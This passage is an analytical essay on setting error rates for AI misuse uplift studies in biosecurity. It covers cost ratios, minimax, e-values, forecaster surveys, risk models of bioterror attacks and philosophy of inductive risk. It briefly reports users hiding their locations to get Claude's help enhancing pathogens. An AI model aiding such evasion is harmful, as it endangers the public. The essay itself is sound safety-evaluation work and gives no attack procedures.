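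In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that a miss in an uplift study is worse than a false alarm when it means overlooking a model that helps someone past a catastrophic threshold. They recommend at least 95 percent power with an alpha of 5 percent, a standard taken from Registered Reports (papers that journals review before the results exist). This is a clear improvement on 80 percent power, but if the 5 percent is one-sided, 95 percent power makes the two error rates equal, which is best only when *K* is 1. Equal rates could be right if danger is unlikely enough to offset the greater harm of a miss, but Vaccaro and colleagues don't make that argument. With the same number of participants and a *K* of 0.1, the best rates would be about 17 percent for false alarms and 1 percent for misses.

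### Minimizing errors or balancing them

Suppose dangerous and harmless models are equally likely, so that *K* is how many times as bad a false alarm is as a miss. Cohen reached a beta of 20 percent by setting this ratio at about 4, which makes the expected losses from the two errors equal, since 5 percent times 4 is the same as 20 percent times 1. But his pair gives the lowest combined loss when the ratio is 2.7. Near the 5 percent cut-off, raising alpha by 0.1 percentage points lowers beta by about 0.27 points, which reduces the combined loss only if a false alarm is less than 2.7 times as bad as a miss. Someone who thinks it is four times as bad would do best to be a little stricter than Cohen, with an alpha of 3.6 percent and a beta of 25 percent, though this reduces the expected loss by less than 3 percent.

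Equalizing the totals can also be justified by minimax, a rule from Abraham Wald's statistical decision theory. Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, traces the idea of replacing error probabilities with losses to the 1939 paper in which Wald introduced that theory. Minimax is for people who can't put a probability on danger, and it minimizes the largest expected loss. If the model is harmless, the expected loss is alpha times the loss from a false alarm. If it is dangerous, the expected loss is beta times the loss from a miss. Moving the cut-off lowers one and raises the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which is the same balance as in Cohen's four-to-one ratio. With *d* = 2.49 and a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, minimax gives an alpha of 28 percent and a beta of 2.8 percent.

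Manski and Tetenov, in *Sufficient Trial Size to Inform Clinical Practice*, chose Wald's approach for medical trials because people rarely agree on what to believe before the data arrive. Maximilian Maier and Daniël Lakens leave the choice open. Their primer *Justify Your Alpha* (2022) describes both ways to replace the default of 5 percent, minimizing the combined error rate or balancing the two errors, and their free software does either. *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* (Lakens and Maier, 2025) explains how to use the software. Another copy of *Introduction to JustifyAlpha* works through an example of 2,000 studies, half of them with a real effect. The conventional rates produce 50 false alarms and 200 misses, or 250 errors. For a one-sided study with *d* = 2.49, the minimizing cut-off would produce about 107 of each, or 214 errors. That reduction is modest, and most of the benefit of choosing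 alpha deliberately comes when one error is more harmful than the other.

Minimax can also give extreme answers. *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs* (2025) considers the worst case over every possible effect size, instead of one stated size. The best alpha is then the harm from a miss divided by the combined harm from a miss and a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, alpha should be 91 percent, and an alpha of 5 percent is right only if a false alarm is 19 times as harmful as a miss. The answers are extreme because an effect just above zero is almost impossible to tell from none, yet the calculation counts missing it as just as harmful as missing a large effect. A tiny uplift is unlikely to matter as much as a large one, so it makes more sense to fix the smallest uplift worth detecting and calculate alpha from that.

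### When running a study makes the decision worse

A developer could also skip the study and always add safeguards. This would never miss a danger, but it would produce a false alarm whenever the model is harmless. In the invented example, the expected loss would be 0.9 units, about half the 1.85 units from running a study and applying the conventional test. Even a free study would therefore leave the developer worse off if it used that test.

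The break-even point follows from dividing every loss by *p* times the cost of a miss. Always adding safeguards then costs *K*, never adding them costs 1, and the conventional test costs 0.05*K* + 0.20. The test is worse than always adding safeguards when

*K* < 0.05*K* + 0.20

or when *K* is below about 0.21. At the other extreme, it is worse than never adding them when *K* is above 16. As *K* falls, the gap becomes enormous. At *K* = 0.01, the conventional test has about 20 times the expected loss of simply adding safeguards, because it still lets through one dangerous model in five.

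*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally. A free study therefore cannot have negative value, since the developer could ignore it. The conventional test does harm at low *K* because it applies a poor cut-off to the study's result. A developer who used the best cut-off would always gain something, though the gain depends heavily on the size of the study. The table below shows the share of expected loss that an optimally used study removes, compared with the best decision the developer could make without one. The middle column is for a study built to the conventional rates (*d* = 2.49), and the others are for studies with a quarter as many participants and four times as many.

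| Cost ratio *K* | Quarter of the participants | Conventional size | Four times the participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 47% | 96% |
| 0.01 | less than 1% | 17% | 91% |
| 0.001 | less than 1% | 3% | 81% |

When *K* is low, a small study is close to useless whatever alpha the researchers choose, because hardly any result it could produce would justify leaving the safeguards off. At *K* = 0.01, a conventional study would clear only about 27 percent of harmless models. A study four times as large would clear 94 percent of them and miss fewer dangerous ones. So when a miss would be very harmful, raising alpha is the right response if the study is already finished, but before it starts, the developer gains far more by recruiting more people.

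These figures leave out the cost of the study and the risk, which OpenAI worried about, that participants learn something dangerous. When the developer would otherwise add safeguards, even a perfect study can only help it avoid unnecessary ones, so the study is worth at most (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. A study may also show *how* a model helps people, and so which safeguards would work, but the formula doesn't include that benefit.

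### Ecology and drug approval

Researchers in other fields have tried choosing alpha this way. In *Setting an Optimal α That Minimizes Errors in Null Hypothesis Significance Tests*, Mudge, Baker and colleagues (2012) proposed that researchers state the smallest effect that would matter, calculate beta for each possible alpha, and pick the alpha that gives the lowest average of alpha and beta. The average can be weighted for unequal costs and prior probabilities, but they treat the hypotheses as equally likely unless there is reliable information about those probabilities.

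One of their examples is a study that compared tadpole numbers in eight lakes that had never held fish and three from which people had removed introduced trout. The original author found a p-value of 0.14 and reported no significant difference, although the restored lakes had only about a third as many tadpoles. With an alpha of 5 percent, the study had a 49 percent chance of missing even a large difference of 1.5 standard deviations. The best alpha for that difference was 19 percent, with a beta of 21 percent. At that alpha, the result would have counted as significant. Mudge and colleagues added that a study with 20 percent error rates can't support a strong conclusion either way.

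Another example compares crop yields on three soils and varies how serious a false alarm is relative to a miss. The best alpha was 0.7 percent if a false alarm was four times as serious as a miss, 1.4 percent if the two were equally serious, and 2.8 percent if a false alarm was only a quarter as serious. All three are stricter than 5 percent because the study had more than enough power to detect the chosen effect. Giving more weight to misses therefore raises the best alpha for a given study, but not always above 5 percent.

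A fixed alpha also implies a different cost ratio in every study. *Evidence that study-specific optimal α levels offer substantial benefits over using α=0.05* (2012) points out this inconsistency in Canada's program for monitoring environmental damage. For the three sizes of uplift study in the table above, an alpha of 5 percent would be optimal at a *K* of 3.6 in the smallest, 2.7 in the middle one and 0.015 in the largest. Researchers who always use 5 percent are unintentionally treating misses as far more important in large studies than in small ones. However, Miller and Ulrich (2019), in *The quest for an optimal alpha*, found that 5 percent is close to the best value in some realistic research settings.

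Drug approval is a closer parallel because a miss, which means rejecting a drug that works, can lead to deaths. A false positive means approving a drug that doesn't work and may have side effects. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, estimated the harm from each error using US data on deaths and disability. On a scale where 1 means death, they scored the severity of each disease and set the harm from medical treatment at 0.07. They assumed that a drug was equally likely to work or not. They chose the number of patients and the cut-off together, since a longer trial exposes more people to a bad drug or delays a good one.

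For pancreatic cancer, with a severity of 0.71, the best trial had 1,027 patients per arm, an alpha of 27.9 percent and 98.8 percent power. For prostate cancer, with a severity of 0.05, the best trial had 2,414 patients per arm, an alpha of 1.2 percent and 98.2 percent power. The formula above gives nearly the same cut-offs as these trials. For pancreatic cancer, the cost ratio is 0.07 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.1, and *d* is 2.83, so the formula puts the cut-off at 0.60, compared with 0.59 in the best trial. For prostate cancer, both cut-offs are 2.25.

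The journal version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives false-alarm rates of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. If the paper's estimates of the harm from each kind of error are right, the usual standard of 2.5 percent is roughly ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer.

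The power figures may matter more for misuse studies than the alphas. Across the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper, the best alpha ranged from about 1 to 28 percent, but the best power was above 98 percent for all except one. Montazerhodjat and Lo also found that a conventional trial, with an alpha of 2.5 percent and 90 percent power, would be the best choice for a rare, mild disease with about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02. If the same reasoning carries over, a misuse study planned with 80 percent power suits a danger that is far from catastrophic.

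### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

Some critics would drop the test altogether. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) objects that the theory of testing has no justification for error rates of 5 percent and 10 to 20 percent, doesn't account for how much is lost when an error occurs, and covers only two options. Choosing alpha based on the losses from each kind of error answers the first objection and part of the second. But Manski also argues, more fundamentally, that people can act without first accepting one hypothesis and rejecting the other. He prefers to compare the actions directly, by how far each could fall short of the best one.

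If a single developer knows the costs and only has to choose whether to add safeguards, a cut-off based on *K* loses no useful information, because the decision is also yes or no. Machete makes a similar point against reformers who want to report p-values without a threshold, arguing that anyone who eventually decides between two hypotheses has used one, whether or not they disclose it. Reporting only "significant" or "not significant" does lose useful information when the readers' costs differ from the researchers' own.

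The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference on its main outcome, but that result alone doesn't show how strongly the trial counts against an effect of a given size. A rough calculation from the number of successes in each arm, using whatever success rate without AI fits best, gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.42 for a model that doubles the odds of success, compared with no effect, and about 0.16 for one that triples them. Someone who saw a 20 percent chance of a doubling and an 80 percent chance of no effect would lower the chance of a doubling to about 10 percent. For a tripling, the same 20 percent would fall to about 4 percent. The trial was therefore moderately good evidence against a tripling and weak evidence against a doubling.

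These updated figures are posterior probabilities, and the rule for adding safeguards works just as well with them. Safeguards are worth adding when the posterior probability of danger is above

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) uses this kind of limit in manufacturing, where an engineer approves a process only if the probability that it falls below standard is within the limit. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the limit is 5 percent. After the trial, the person in the example would still want safeguards against a doubling but could go without safeguards against a tripling.

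Posterior probabilities also help when there are more than two options. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal testing partly because regulators don't currently face a single go/no-go decision about uplift. That is a good reason to avoid a single yes-or-no test, but the losses still need to be weighed. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause a loss of 100 units. Strict safeguards impose a loss of 10 units and prevent all the harm, while light ones impose a loss of 2 and prevent 70 percent of it. Releasing the model unprotected then has the lowest expected loss if the probability of danger is below about 3 percent, light safeguards have the lowest between 3 and 27 percent, and strict ones have the lowest above that. A test of only whether the probability is above 10 percent, the break-even point between strict safeguards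 and none, would never lead anyone to choose the light ones.

The two-hypothesis model is also a simplification, because real uplift can be any size and missing a larger uplift is worse. *Can expected error costs justify testing a hypothesis at multiple alpha levels* notes that other researchers have extended the calculation to a continuous range of true effects. It also considers testing at several alpha levels instead of searching for a single best one, which would let readers who weigh missed dangers and false alarms differently use the same study.

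### Changing the costs after seeing the data

The harm from either error may change during a study. For instance, if another company released an equally capable model without safeguards, adding safeguards to this one would prevent less harm. Researchers using an ordinary test can't respond by changing alpha afterward. *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* (Chugg, Lardy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an epidemiologist who waits for the p-value and then claims significance at whatever level it reaches. If she would have done this for any p-value up to 0.10, her actual false positive rate is 10 percent, even when the p-value she reports is 0.01.

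A developer using the likelihood ratio and *K* only has to recalculate *K* when the losses change. Chugg and colleagues show that Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a prior probability such as *p*, handle changing losses without any adjustment. But these methods don't guarantee a limit on the false positive rate that holds whatever the prior.

E-values are a newer way to keep a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. An e-value is a nonnegative number calculated from the data that averages at most 1 if the model is harmless, so a large e-value is evidence of uplift. For two simple hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is an e-value. Researchers who want an alpha of 5 percent report uplift when the e-value reaches 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.

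Grünwald showed why this helps when there are several possible responses. He imagined a vaccination program with three levels of action, which would lead to losses of 20, 100 and 500 times the permitted expected loss if the vaccine didn't work. If officials follow the natural rule of taking the strongest action for which the p-value times the loss stays within the limit, the expected loss is 2.6 times the limit. It can be even higher if they choose which action to consider after seeing the data. Replacing the p-value with 1 divided by the e-value keeps the expected loss within the limit in both cases, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) draws the same distinction between the two methods. A developer with several levels of safeguard could use the e-value rule and set the losses for each level after the study.

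This flexibility reduces statistical power. In a study with *d* = 2.49, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 only when the observed gap is at least 2.45 standard errors, so the chance of detecting a dangerous model drops from 80 to about 52 percent. The guarantee also applies to false alarms. It limits the expected loss from adding safeguards to harmless models, and misses are minimized only within that limit, which is the wrong priority when a miss is the worse error. To apply the guarantee to misses, researchers would have to start by assuming that the model is dangerous and require strong enough evidence to reject that assumption.

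## Can the probabilities and costs be estimated well enough?

The cost ratio *K* depends on the probability *p* that the model is dangerous, the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm. Nobody can measure any of these directly, but a developer doesn't need precise values. For a study designed around the conventional error rates, relying on the test is better than always or never adding safeguards when *K* is between about 0.21 and 16. Below that range, it is better to always add safeguards, and above it, to never add them. The range spans a factor of 76, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two or three will often lead to the same decision.

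### What forecasters expect

Most of the evidence on *p* comes from surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. The first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. It then asked how the risk would change in 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular level of ability.

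In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. In the second scenario, it fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

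These are probabilities of an epidemic, whereas *p* is the probability that a model gives serious uplift, but they put a rough ceiling on *p*. If the overall risk is 0.3 percent and the risk given the ability is 1.25 percent, the ability can be at most 0.3 ÷ 1.25, or 24 percent, likely. Otherwise, that scenario alone would exceed the overall risk. If the risk without the ability were 0.2 percent, *p* would be about 10 percent. These estimates are good only to an order of magnitude, because group medians don't have to be consistent with each other as one person's forecasts should be.

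Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5 percent.

A second survey suggests that people didn't revise their views that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. The median risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was again 0.3 percent. The respondents and the wording differed from the first survey, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason to be wary when people forecast how much a future test result would change their minds. Estimates also varied widely. A quarter of respondents put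 the risk at 0.005 percent or lower and another quarter put it at 1 percent or higher, a 200-fold difference.

The same people predicted the results of Active Site's laboratory trial. Superforecasters came closest, with median predictions of 8 percent success without AI and 16 percent with it. The actual rates were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. The virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. A small change seems reasonable, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success, and the outbreak question also covered laboratory accidents, many of which would have nothing to do with AI.

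The forecasters expected 7 percent of the group with AI to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent if someone repeated it in 2030. If a repeat found 25 percent success with AI and 5 percent without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. Most of them seem to have thought such a large gain was unlikely soon, but the median forecasts aren't enough to tell how unlikely.

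### The sceptical reading, and what came later

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the early studies and concluded that the available evidence did not support the popular concerns. One study that reported a danger had no internet-only group for comparison. The RAND and OpenAI studies had one, and neither found a significant difference. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving full details. Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early part of an attack, which takes specialist skills, materials and a laboratory as well. They called for research on the whole chain from information to harm.

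The argument about the chain is stronger than the other, which relies on non-significant results from studies that could detect only large effects.

Since then, the evidence from work on computers has moved sharply against the sceptics. Zhang and colleagues found roughly fourfold uplift among novices. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, on work that combines biology and programming. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts, and one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. The laboratory evidence from novices is much weaker, and the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes it as mixed.

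The null result in the laboratory may also be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's chat logs and notebooks. On one task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI arm as getting a computer-based step right. The notebooks showed that only 29 had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of the 56 finished the task. Success at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41 percent (12 of 29), not the 21 percent (12 of 56) implied by the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the trial as evidence about current models, but it doesn't prove that newer models would produce uplift, because people who made the wrong choice might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

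A range of 1 to 30 percent for *p* seems defensible for a new model. Someone who gives most weight to the laboratory trial would choose a value near the bottom, and someone who thinks bad advice was the main obstacle would choose one near the top.

### From uplift to an attack

A gain in a study harms nobody unless someone uses it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) breaks the risk down as

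risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempted attacks per year, *P* is the chance of completing every stage and *H* is the harm from a successful attack. *P* is itself a product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier ones. The paper argues that even very large uplift with information may not raise *P* much while the physical stages remain very hard.

If the other stages are hard, the absolute risk can stay small even when AI raises it by a large proportion. If AI raises success at one stage from 5 to 50 percent, *P* rises tenfold however hard the other stages are, but a rise from one in a million to ten in a million still leaves a small chance. If people already succeed at that stage half the time without AI, *P* can at most double. The paper also warns that automated laboratories could turn physical obstacles into informational ones, which AI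 could help with.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to fill in such a formula. Experts, guided by test results, estimate each factor with and without AI, and a simulation combines the uncertainties in their estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) takes a similar approach to the risk of a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic. He considers a model that enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helps them with planning. The table multiplies together his central estimates for those graduates.

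| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with the resources | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share able to do the laboratory work | 1% | 11% |
| Share who would not be caught or otherwise stopped | 33% | 33% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| **Expected attacks per year** | **0.002** | **0.044** |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
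| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| **Expected deaths per year** | **about 1,000** | **about 22,000** |

(Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who *would* be caught or stopped, but he treats it elsewhere as a success rate, and his totals only work that way.)

Expected deaths rise 22-fold. A factor of 11 comes from greater success in the laboratory, which an uplift study can measure. The remaining factor of two is Righetti's assumption that more people would try if they knew AI made success more likely, and no uplift study can test that.

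The least reliable estimate is the number of people who would attempt an attack. Righetti relied partly on historical cases, counting about two comparable ones in 30 years, and his range for graduates runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million. More recently, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Some people are clearly trying to get around restrictions, but five cases with unknown motives aren't enough to estimate the rate of attempted attacks.

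Adding biology PhDs and the general public to the same calculation gives about 4,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 34,000 with it. Righetti's simulations give medians of 2,000 and 14,000, and he values the increase of 12,000 at about $100 billion a year. His medians are probably lower because a few very bad possibilities pull the average up. Expected loss depends on the average, so the medians understate the expected harm from a missed danger. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average increase is around 50,000 deaths a year.

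Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their combined median rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year, but the experts' median rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. They had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

The second survey allows a rough check. Forecasters put the annual risk of an outbreak at 0.7 percent if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, up from 0.3 percent. At 2.5 million deaths per outbreak, that increase is 10,000 additional expected deaths a year. But the figure of 2.5 million is Righetti's, and forecasters who hear of a large uplift may also conclude that AI is advancing quickly in general. Some of the 0.4 percentage-point increase would then come from models other than the one in the trial.

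For the same reason, only part of the increase counts as the cost of one developer's miss. If attackers could get equally good help from another model, safeguards on this one would prevent little. The harm also depends on how long the mistake lasts. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, published lessons from the laboratory trial that include a proposal to run similar trials about every six months. If a later trial revealed a danger, a developer that controls access to its model could tighten the safeguards, but one that had released its model for anyone to download could not. If exposure lasts six months, and half of the harm is avoidable because other models don't offer the same help, $100 billion a year becomes a cost of $25 billion.

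### What a false alarm costs

The first cost of unnecessary safeguards is building them. METR says recent filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of software engineers months to develop. The filters also refuse some legitimate scientific questions. A developer that starts building them only after a study finds a danger may have to delay its release. METR advises building them early, because testing and customer feedback can make them cheaper and reduce unnecessary refusals. A developer that already has a good filter would lose much less by applying it to one more harmless model.

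Invented figures can illustrate the scale of these costs. Twenty engineers working for six months, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $5 million. If the filter also made 100,000 biologists lose an hour a week for those six months, at $100 an hour, the lost time would cost about $250 million. If a new model would create $1 billion a month more value than the one it replaces, a three-month delay would cost $3 billion. The relevant loss is the value to users, which may be more or less than the developer's lost revenue.

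False alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones. With a *p* of 10 percent, about 64 percent of the alarms from a conventional study would be real. The best cut-off when *K* is 0.1 has a false positive rate of 38 percent, and only 22 percent of its alarms would be real. The lower share doesn't matter if safeguards follow automatically from the result. But if managers or regulators grew tired of alarms and ignored half of them, the chance of leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be about 51 percent, compared with 20 percent for a conventional study whose alarms they always acted on. A developer that wants to use a looser threshold should therefore commit to its response before the study starts.

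### Where the verdict flips

We can use these ranges to calculate how much a false alarm can cost before *K* reaches 0.21. The table uses three values for the cost of a miss. The middle value is the $25 billion calculated above. The low value, $1 billion, is based on the subject-matter experts' estimated increase of 2,000 deaths a year, with six months of exposure and a tenth of the harm avoidable. The high value, $400 billion, is based on an increase of 50,000 deaths lasting a full year, with nearly all of the harm avoidable. Each death counts as a loss of $8.75 million, the figure Righetti used.

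| Probability of danger (*p*) | Miss costs $1 billion | Miss costs $25 billion | Miss costs $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $53 million | $850 million |
| 10% | $23 million | $580 million | $9.4 billion |
| 30% | $90 million | $2.3 billion | $36 billion |

If a false alarm costs less than the amount shown, always adding safeguards is better than relying on the conventional test. If it costs more than 76 times that amount, never adding them is better.

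If a filter costs $5 million and has little other effect, *K* is below 0.21 in eight of the nine cells. At $250 million, enough to include the cost of many refused questions, *K* is below 0.21 in five cells and above 16 in one. At $3 billion, the cost of the three-month delay, the best choice ranges from always delaying in two cells to never delaying in two others, with the conventional test best in the remaining five.

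The probability and cost estimates are good enough to support using cheap, targeted filters, which are justified across nearly the whole range of forecasts. The estimates aren't good enough to settle whether a long delay is justified, because that depends on numbers that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

Better forecasts of *p* would help less than better estimates of the costs. Raising *p* from 1 to 30 percent changes *K* by a factor of 42, but the cost of a miss varies by a factor of 400 in the table, and the invented costs of a false alarm vary by a factor of 600. The easiest way to narrow the range is probably to measure how many legitimate users a filter obstructs, because a developer can do that without waiting for an attack.

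### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The high estimate for a miss depends heavily on rare, very large epidemics, and some forecasts give these even more weight. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of a genetically engineered pathogen killing more than 1 percent of the world's population, or about 80 million people. Superforecasters put the chance by 2050 at 1.5 percent and domain experts at 8 percent, which is about 0.06 and 0.35 percent a year for 2030 to 2050. The lower figure implies at least 48,000 expected deaths a year, though this includes all kinds of attackers, not only the lone ones in Righetti's model.

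This leads to a serious objection, because *K* shrinks toward zero as the possible loss grows, however small *p* is. At $8.75 million per life, the death of 8 billion people would be a loss of $70 quadrillion, and preventing a one-in-a-million chance of it would be worth $70 billion. A developer who couldn't rule out such a chance would have to restrict even a spelling checker at almost any price. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed mugger who gets the victim's wallet by promising a large enough reward.

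One reply is to cap the loss. A cap keeps the expected loss finite, but $70 quadrillion is already finite, so the cap would have to be much lower to help, and any particular choice looks arbitrary. A more useful check is to remove the extreme cases and see whether the decision changes. Righetti found that leaving out epidemics with more than 100 million deaths lowered most estimates of the average toll from 1–4.5 million to 0.4–1.1 million. Suppose this cut the cost of a miss fivefold, from $25 billion to $5 billion. With a *p* of 10 percent, always adding safeguards would still beat the conventional test if a false alarm cost less than about $117 million. Removing the extremes therefore wouldn't change the decision to add a $5 million filter, but it might change the decision to add a $250 million one.

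Unnecessary safeguards could also contribute to a catastrophe, for example by slowing research on vaccines. The superforecasters' figures imply that a natural pandemic of the same size is about as likely as an engineered one between 2030 and 2050, at 0.06 percent a year. On those figures, safeguards that cut the engineered risk by a tenth but raised the natural risk by a tenth would not reduce the overall risk. The domain experts put the natural risk at 0.21 percent, and on their figures the same safeguards would reduce the overall risk slightly. A narrow filter is unlikely to set back vaccine research that much, but a long delay to a model that many scientists would use could plausibly do more damage. A developer who counts remote catastrophes from misuse therefore also has to look for those that safeguards could contribute to, although this argument doesn't show that the two risks cancel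 out.

Decision rules that don't need a value for *p* are of limited help. Minimax, which minimizes the largest expected loss, makes this problem worse because it ignores how unlikely the catastrophe is. A better option is to look for safeguards that do well across the plausible range of inputs, as the $5 million filter does in the table. The developer still has to decide which probabilities are too small to include, and any such limit should apply to all developers' releases together, not to each one separately. A developer could ignore anything below one in 10,000, since no uplift study could distinguish such a chance from zero. But if developers released 1,000 models, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be nearly 10 percent.

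## Should error rates follow the consequences, or stay at one fixed standard?

If the best error rates depend on the probability of danger and the cost of each mistake, two teams with different estimates of these could report opposite findings from the same data. That seems like a good reason to hold everyone to one standard. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century about whether the consequences of a mistake should affect what scientists accept as true, and statisticians more recently had a similar argument about the 5 percent threshold.

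### The drug, the belt buckles and the monkeys

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that science itself requires value judgments because scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses. No amount of evidence completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. For Rudner, how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He thought researchers using statistics make this judgment when they choose a significance level.

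A misuse study is more like Rudner's drug example than his belt buckle example. By his reasoning, a developer should want strong evidence before accepting that a model gives no dangerous uplift. The conventional test instead requires strong evidence before concluding that there is uplift, and people often treat a failure to find uplift as a sign of safety.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing the consequences, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because the consequences depend on what other people do with the result. Suppose a scientist tests whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor who plans to give it to children needs more confidence than a vet who plans to give it to pet monkeys. No single verdict suits them both, and always using the strictest standard would be wrong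 for the vet. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

An uplift study can also inform very different decisions. Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and that a miss would cost $25 billion. It could prevent the harm with a $5 million filter or a $3 billion delay. For a study designed to the conventional error rates, the best alpha is about 90 percent for the filter and about 10 percent for the delay, so the developer should add the filter after almost any result but delay the release only if the evidence is fairly strong. Knowing only that a result was "not significant at 5 percent" isn't enough to make either decision.

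Rudner had expected this kind of reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10 percent, which takes the same kind of judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted this objection among the most serious difficulties for his view, along with the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability, and he conceded that the difficulties might be fatal.

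In misuse studies, experts' estimates of the risk can differ 200-fold, so any single probability mostly reflects whom the researchers asked. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by reporting likelihood ratios, which don't require a prior probability.

### Judgments inside the data

Jeffrey's division of labor works only if scientists can hand over the evidence before anyone weighs the consequences of an error. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas argued that they often can't, because they risk errors at every stage, including when they choose a method and classify what they see.

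Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumors each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 couldn't agree on some slides, so they voted, and four votes counted as a consensus. The new count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

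Pathologists will miss some cancers if they call every borderline growth harmless, and raise some false alarms if they call them all cancerous. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally spread these errors evenly across the groups, but it couldn't here because the rats on higher doses had other signs of poisoning in their livers and also had most of the borderline growths. In Douglas's view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they can't count as evidence themselves.

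Uplift studies involve similar choices. In a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten people with no laboratory experience to attempt a harmless three-day procedure. Five had ChatGPT and the internet, and five had only the internet. Everyone could try twice, and a final test checked whether they had made the intended product. The results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* support several definitions of success:

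| Definition of success | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts, product confirmed | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished on the first attempt, product confirmed | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

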